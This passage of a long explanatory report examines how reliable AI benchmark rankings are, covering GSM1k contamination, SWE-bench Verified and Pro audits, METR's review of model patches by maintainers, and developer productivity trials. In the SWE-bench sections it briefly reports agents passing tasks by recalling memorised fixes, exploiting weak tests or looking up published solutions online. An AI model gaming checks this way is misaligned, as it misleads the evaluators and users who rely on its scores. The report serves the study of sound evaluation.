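The largest drops were about 8 points. On tests of this size, a model scoring near 80% is unlikely to drop more than about 3 points by chance. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped a lot, which suggests that their makers had optimized them for the benchmark. The frontier models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all.

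Even the models whose scores fell most could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model over 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation. A model tends to give a higher probability to text that it saw in training, so they measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems:

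(1 / c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is the next token and c is the number of characters in the problem. Dividing by c makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. Models that gave GSM8K a higher probability also tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the paper's Kendall's tau of 0.29 fits the lower reading better.)

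The relationship is loose. Mixtral-8x22b assigned GSM8K the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts. A Mistral model trained with rewards for each step of a solution had one of the largest falls, although it assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. The public training data for the Llemma models includes a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores barely fell. Memorised test items therefore explain only part of the falls. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

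Image models with similar ImageNet scores lost similar amounts on the rebuilt test, but language models with similar GSM8K scores could lose 8 points or none on GSM1k, depending on who had made them. A model from a family with large drops could therefore lead another by several points on GSM8K but trail it on GSM1k.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, argues that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring them. He has written a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and an essay with the same title. According to an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

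In the essay, Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not, and he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He uses this to explain how benchmarks guided a decade of real progress in image recognition when, by statistical theory, they should have failed. The theory requires test items to be locked away, but researchers put them online and tested against them for years.

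His strongest example is *ImageNot* (2024), which built a set of images from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, matching only its size. It retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet period from scratch on the new images, and they ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

All the designs in that experiment learned from the same images. Language models do not share training data, and Hardt accepts that this weakens his case when it is applied to them. One model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another has, and he compares it to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

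He also sees a problem with leaderboards that combine many tasks, since every way of merging several rankings into one has flaws. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. X beats Y on the first two and Y beats X on the third, so X leads with an average rank of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but place between Y and X on the third, X's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. Y stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither X nor Y has changed.

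### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one model family may appear better than another because it was trained more on the kind of task in the test. To correct for this, they proposed fine-tuning each model, which means training it a little further, on the same task-relevant examples before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model on up to 50,000 practice examples, picked its best version using a separate set of examples, and then tested that version. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks, with and without this training.

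| Agreement between rankings (average Kendall's tau) | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |

When tau rises from 0.52 to 0.76, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders falls from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gain for GSM8K and MathQA from a method that needs no practice data.

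To check whether fine-tuning created the agreement by making the models alike, the team ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites. For models without instruction training, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to bring out differences that were already there. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51).

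The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times the size of another should score higher on almost any test. Size differences therefore account for some of the agreement, but they do so equally with and without practice, so they can't explain the improvement. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning went wrong, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Nobody can run the test on models whose makers don't allow fine-tuning, including some commercial ones.

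Unlike an ordinary leaderboard, the method ranks models by what they can achieve after adaptation, which suits a company that plans to train a model on its own data. Performance without adaptation matters more to someone who will use a model as it comes, and there the agreement is still 0.52. The researchers say both kinds of test are needed.

### One score from 38 benchmarks

If a single underlying ability decides most results, it should be possible to estimate it from whatever tests a model has taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, attempted this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the others at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their formula is

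score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. It has the same form as the item response formula for shortened benchmarks, but applies to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 4. GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, should score 28%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%. The researchers know only the real scores, so they use a computer to estimate the other values. It starts with every capability (C) and difficulty (D) at zero, then adjusts them and the steepness (α) until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous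 words refer to, at 0.

Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, but two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The method also avoids the problem of saturation, because it can use easy tests to tell weak models apart and hard tests to tell strong ones apart.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models, though it was fitted to those same scores. It also tracks a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, better than most single benchmarks do.

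The scale's prediction errors differ by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models do the reverse. O3-mini-high scores 2.29 on the scale, just ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 2.26, but that order is not a reliable guide for choosing a programming model.

Ho and colleagues are frank about what the number leaves out:

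- It ignores speed and price.
- It treats ability as one quantity. They cite an analysis that found a second, which its author named "Claudiness": strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.
- It inherits the faults of the benchmarks, which lean toward mathematics and reasoning, contain errors and often lack realism.
- Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses.
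- It depends on how people divide up tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### Rankings that diverge

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, dispute that benchmarks of "intelligence" can predict which model people will prefer. They compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a visual rule from a few examples, with votes on LMArena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. (ARC-AGI is unrelated to the ARC school science questions.) A model that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better in the votes. Puzzle scores also poorly predicted results on tests of school science, extracting names from text, and programming.

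The evidence is a set of charts, so it is hard to tell how many pairs of models changed order and how many of those changes were larger than chance would produce. The two tests can disagree without either being bad, because solving puzzles is different from pleasing readers, and votes may reward an answer's tone as well as its content.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations in European languages and compared its ranking of five of those models with four other rankings.

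| Compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (preference votes) | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.40 | 3 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.20 | 4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 0.00 | 5 |

Agreement was highest with the other conversation-based test, and there was none with the web research test. The paper acknowledges that five models are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if the tests draw on different skills.

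Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality, which they define as a model's average performance over the whole range of tasks it may face, instead of looking for an underlying intelligence. This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but someone still has to decide how much each task counts. If model X scores 90% on programming and 60% on writing, and model Y scores 70% and 85%, Y has the higher plain average (77.5% to 75%). If programming makes up 70% of the work, X has the higher average (81% to 74.5%), so two users with different work can both be right to rank the models differently.

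### When to expect the same order

Image models in the table above that scored within a point of each other had drops that differed by at most 0.6 points, so even a one-point lead was fairly likely to hold. For language models from different makers, GSM1k suggests that a lead may need to be as large as 8 points to hold, and Parupudi's experiments with option labels showed that it can need to be larger still when the harness changes.

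Specialised training makes a model's rank less stable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe responses, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. The three models whose ranks varied most had all received extra training for finance or medicine, and one of them moved across nine of the 13 places. Ranks were much steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle, where a buyer is most likely to need help choosing.

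A rebuilt test can also preserve the ranking of models without making that ranking more useful. Gevers and Daelemans (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026) ran 23 open models on four tests of common sense and on versions that the two researchers or others had filtered or reworded to remove faults. Three of the four new versions ranked the models in roughly the same order as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, a rewording of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans helped make.

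They then tried eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking a story character's false beliefs. None of the repaired benchmarks was reliably better than its original at predicting results on these tasks. On average, a model's rank on a common-sense benchmark differed by six places from its rank on one of the tasks, and the benchmark's top three shared little more than one model with the task's top three. Some of that is noise, because the tasks had only 31 to about 200 items each, and on 31 items the standard error can reach 9 points. But results on two of the tasks, the one about false beliefs and one about physical events, were fairly predictable with similar numbers of items, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the poor predictions on the others.

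A benchmark's ranking of models is therefore most reliable when their scores are far apart, they had similar training and ran in the same harness, and the new test calls for the same skill as the old one. It is a poor basis for choosing between close competitors from different developers, or for choosing a model for work unlike the benchmark's tasks.

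## SWE-bench, its audits and the judgement of code maintainers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is closer to most paid work than exam questions or school mathematics are, because its items are problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. These projects keep their code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. A user describes a problem in a post called an issue. Someone writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then either ask for changes or merge the patch, which makes it part of the project.

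### From a bug report to a score

Each SWE-bench task gives a model the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood just before the fix was merged. The model produces a patch by working as an agent, which means that it takes many steps by itself, using a program called a scaffold to open files, run commands and edit code.

The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, small programs that check how the code behaves. The first group comes from the original pull request and fails on the old code but passes after the real fix. The second group passes both before and after the real fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The model has no access to the tests, and it solves the task only if every test passes.

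OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task. A function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test checks that the function returns the right expression, so any correct fix will pass.

In one flawed task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The hidden test requires the code to display a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. An agent that made the setting work instead would fail.

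OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers to remove such tasks, and hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other faults as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the rest by including as many tasks as possible that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the others at random.

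GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise came because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of software work. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes. The developers estimated that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

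### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit to find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown. The audit covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

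They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the solution. For a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions. A working patch that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one of them.
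- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which had given o3 trouble. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more faulty tasks among the 362 outside the audit. Brand and Denain had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. OpenAI may have found more faults because it had far more people look at each task.

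If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time. But models did solve some of them, and OpenAI suspected that the models had memorized the answers.

### Fixes recalled from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

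To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the real fix and varied its prompts to draw out details, while another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions.

Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only a task's identification number, yet it produced Django's new rule for valid usernames and its correct place in the file. GPT-5.2 reproduced a new condition in Django's login code word for word. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, where it could reject users who log in with something other than a username. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines from the astronomy library Astropy that the real fix deletes.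 Every agent can read those lines in the old code during the task, so having memorized them gives a model little advantage.

The audit shows that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds to a score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their SWE-bench results when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

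OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. In its checks of Pro, OpenAI had found less contamination and no case of a model recalling a complete fix from memory.

### SWE-bench Pro and a second reversal

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with a written list of requirements, and many need changes to several files. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

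In July 2026, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI published an audit of it, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

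Models can pass some broken tasks, so a score of 80.3% is possible on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken. The best model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks, but only about 512 were sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

Different faults push scores in different directions, as these examples from the two benchmarks show.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
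| Test too strict | The tests need a function name that the issue doesn't give | Lower |
| Requirement missing from the description | The tests cover three bugs and the description only one | Lower |
| Description contradicts the tests | The description names one type of input and the test supplies another | Lower |
| Test too weak | A storage feature that never finds anything still passes | Higher |
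| Description gives away the fix | The text says which block of code to change | Higher |
| Fix in the training data | The model recalls an unstated parameter name | Higher |

These effects don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the project's history can pass an unreasonable test that a better programmer would fail. The faults can therefore change how models rank as well as their scores.

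Weak tests are hard to find because nothing looks wrong when a patch passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an estimate that agents could pass 5.3% of Verified tasks without fixing the issue. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found a much larger problem by writing plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that catch them. The added tests strengthened the checks on 251 of the 500 Verified tasks and newly rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points.

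The ranking changed too. One agent rose from eighth to second and another fell from 15th to 22nd, although they started less than a point apart. Since a program wrote the new tests, some may be too strict, so part of the 14.6 points could come from good patches that the tests rejected.

### The repaired version of Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) discarded 89 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and repaired 391 of the rest. After an engineer corrected a task description that the audits had flagged, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix, wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They also blocked ways agents had passed without doing the work, such as finding the published fix online.

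They changed or removed 66% of the tasks, but fewer than that were unfair. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to run fewer unrelated tests. They changed or removed 212 tasks, or 29%, because of faults in the descriptions or tests, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

Scores were far higher after the repairs. In one task from the security scanner Vuls, the scanner can't read an application's name. The hidden test expects "Sample", but the original description didn't say to drop the ending from the folder name "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before that detail was added, and all five systems tested afterwards solved it.

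The table shows eight of the 11 systems tested, with their results on all 642 remaining tasks and on the 51 hardest.

| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
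| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The team found some of the faults by studying where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so the repairs could have favoured those models. But Kimi K3, which wasn't used in that search, also scored 97.5%. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the correct fixes for all the tasks were public before these models existed, and blocking internet access during the test doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

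The scaffold now seems to matter less for strong models than it did in 2024, when GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three open models with three scaffolds each. Scores varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for the weaker Inkling.

Frontier models can therefore nearly always produce a patch that passes a fair set of tests. Maintainers may still reject the patch, because they also care whether the code is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program alone.

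### Maintainers review the patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers that question. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These models are all now several generations old.

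The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it was at the time of the issue. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They reviewed patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again.

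The main analysis covers patches that passed the automated tests. METR counted patches that failed as rejected. It also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to require the agents to write tests. Both choices helped the models.

Maintainers can disagree about a perfectly good patch, so METR mixed in 47 patches by humans that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

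adjusted rate = share of patches merged / share of human patches merged

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches and 68% of the human ones, the model's adjusted rate is 34% / 68% = 50%. A model whose patches were as acceptable as the human ones would get 100%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 39 of every 100 patches that passed the tests, or 58 after adjustment. METR describes roughly half of the passing patches as unacceptable, which is slightly more than the adjusted figure of 42%.

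METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty from this adjustment. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of 6.8 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so there is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard. The models' adjusted scores were again about half their test scores.

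### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers chose among three reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches broke other code, and some passed the tests but did not properly solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than the Claude models'.

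The rejections for faulty behaviour support the finding of *SWE-ABS* that the tests miss real mistakes. How much poor style matters, however, depends on the project. A company that wants a quick internal tool may not care about it, but volunteers who will maintain a project for ten years have good reason to.

### Is progress slower by the maintainers' standard?

METR also reported that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, and called this weak evidence. The table compares this result with the average gap for different parts of the data, with standard errors in brackets.

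| Data | Average gap, in points | Slower rise in merge rate, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row and is always at least three times its standard error. The difference in speed is less reliable because the trend is based on only five models. It is less than twice its standard error in the main analysis, shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant when GPT-5 is left out, and reverses for scikit-learn.

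Even if passing patches were no worse than before, the merge rate would rise by fewer percentage points than the pass rate. For example, if maintainers always merged 58% of passing patches, a 30-point rise in the pass rate would raise the merge rate by about 17 points.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take a similar, short time, so METR had to extrapolate well beyond the data. It is confident only that the tests give much longer times than the maintainers' decisions do.

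### One issue in 27, or 59.4%?

METR's method assumes that maintainers would have rejected the patches that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of Verified seems to contradict this, since it found that many tests reject correct solutions. METR checked the assumption by having maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

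The two results come from different samples, and neither gives a reliable error rate. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check in three projects, and were not a random sample.

OpenAI's engineers and METR's maintainers also judged different things. The engineers assessed whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch. If an agent writes a bad patch for a task with unfair tests, OpenAI's audit counts the task as flawed but METR's check does not.

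The check covered only 27 issues, so even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of wrongly rejected patches could be as high as 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. METR's conclusion that test scores overstate merge rates would still hold, but the estimated size of the gap depends on this haphazard check.

### One attempt and no feedback

METR's most important reservation is that the agents had no chance to revise their work. In a real project, a maintainer who dislikes a patch says why, and the author usually fixes it. The human patches in the study were finished versions that projects had already accepted, while the models' patches were first attempts. METR therefore doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could have solved many of the quality problems.

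There are other limits:

- The study covers one scaffold and three projects, none of them Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified.
- The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that they normally rely on.
- They may have recognised the human patches, or guessed from the style that a model had written others.
- Maintainers' standards may change as AI writes more of the code they review.

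METR thinks the gap may partly explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its 2025 trial. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects even a two- to tenfold shortfall to close quickly at the current pace of progress.

Counting how many agthe pull requests from agents real projects merge would avoid the artificial setting, but *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 of them by hand and concluded that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's ability. Some are merged only because a human reviewer guides the agent or repairs the code, and others are rejected for reasons unrelated to the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

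### Newer models and maintainers' criteria

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests newer models against maintainers' standards (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Cognition worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. For each task, they listed what a patch must do to be merged and what would make it better. A patch that fails any merge requirement scores zero, and the others earn points for quality.

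| Model | 50 hardest tasks | 100 hardest tasks | All 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model in June 2026 and has since been overtaken. Its score of 13.4% covers only the hardest third of the tasks and includes deductions for minor style faults, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would reject 87% of its work.

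Some of the essential rules are strict. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. An experienced maintainer could reasonably insist on using the function for every line, though a single review comment would probably be enough to get this fixed.

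In FrontierCode, tests and a language model grade patches against rules written by maintainers, who don't read the patches themselves. The scores therefore depend on how well the model judges code. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. The published scores don't separate patches that didn't work from those that worked but broke another rule, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that gives a score of zero to agents caught looking up solutions online, and notes that version 2.0 has since replaced it on Cognition's leaderboard.

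### Issues rewritten as ordinary requests

Developers usually give coding agents less detail than people put in GitHub bug reports. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks in Verified and Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, while 7% of the benchmark tasks contained so little detail.

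The team then took 381 tasks from the two benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 sort each description into parts, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the fault. They shortened the descriptions to match what real users provide and rewrote them in a casual style. The code and the hidden tests stayed the same.

| Model | Original description | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|
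| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. Only two of the 21 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Both changes came from MiMo V2.5 Pro, which rose from fourth to second. Kim and colleagues report that it gained a significant 3.7 points on Qwen3.7 Plus, but the scores in their table give a gain of only 1.5. The two models were within a point of each other both times, so the swap is weak evidence to a buyer that one is better than the other.

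To find out what caused the fall, the team removed one part of the description at a time for four of the models. The casual style made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce the fault and details of the user's computer had little effect, but removing the statement of what should happen instead lowered the score by 8 points. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered the score by 3.4 points on average. Only 5% of real requests include this information.

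These falls come partly from the hidden tests, which still check for the behaviour that the original issue described, even when the shortened request no longer mentions it. An agent that makes a different but sensible choice fails. OpenAI counted missing requirements of this kind as faults in Verified. A real user would see the result and say what they had meant, but these agents got only one message. The study also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what users want. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents should ask users what behaviour they want before starting work.

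## Trials of software developers working with AI

The maintainers who rejected many test-passing patches were judging code that models had written alone. Most programmers work with the model, asking it for code, then checking the code, fixing it and sometimes throwing it away. Whether this saves time depends on the programmer and the task as well as the model.

Uplift is the change in a person's results that comes from using AI. For a task with a clear end, researchers can measure it as a change in time:

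change = (time with AI / time without AI) − 1

A result of −50% means that the task took half as long with AI.

A benchmark score can't show how much time AI will save a developer. Suppose a developer could finish a task alone in T minutes. Trying AI first takes c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and it works with probability p. If it fails, the developer starts again without it. The expected time is c + (1 − p)T, which is shorter than T only if p is greater than c / T. If c is 25 minutes and T is 60, the model has to succeed more than 42% of the time. For an expert who needs only 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 83%. The same model could therefore speed up one developer and slow down another, and a benchmark score is at best an estimate of p.

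A randomised trial assigns AI use at random, so apart from the AI, the two groups differ only by chance. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't wouldn't isolate its effect, because keen users may be faster programmers anyway and people tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from open-source projects they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each.

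Fixing the tasks beforehand avoided a weakness of earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both without more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code. Some earlier laboratory trials also used fixed tasks. One found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, which resembles a lot of the code in models' training data.

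When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The correlation between the developers' forecast and actual times was about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged how AI affected the time taken.

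The 19% comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

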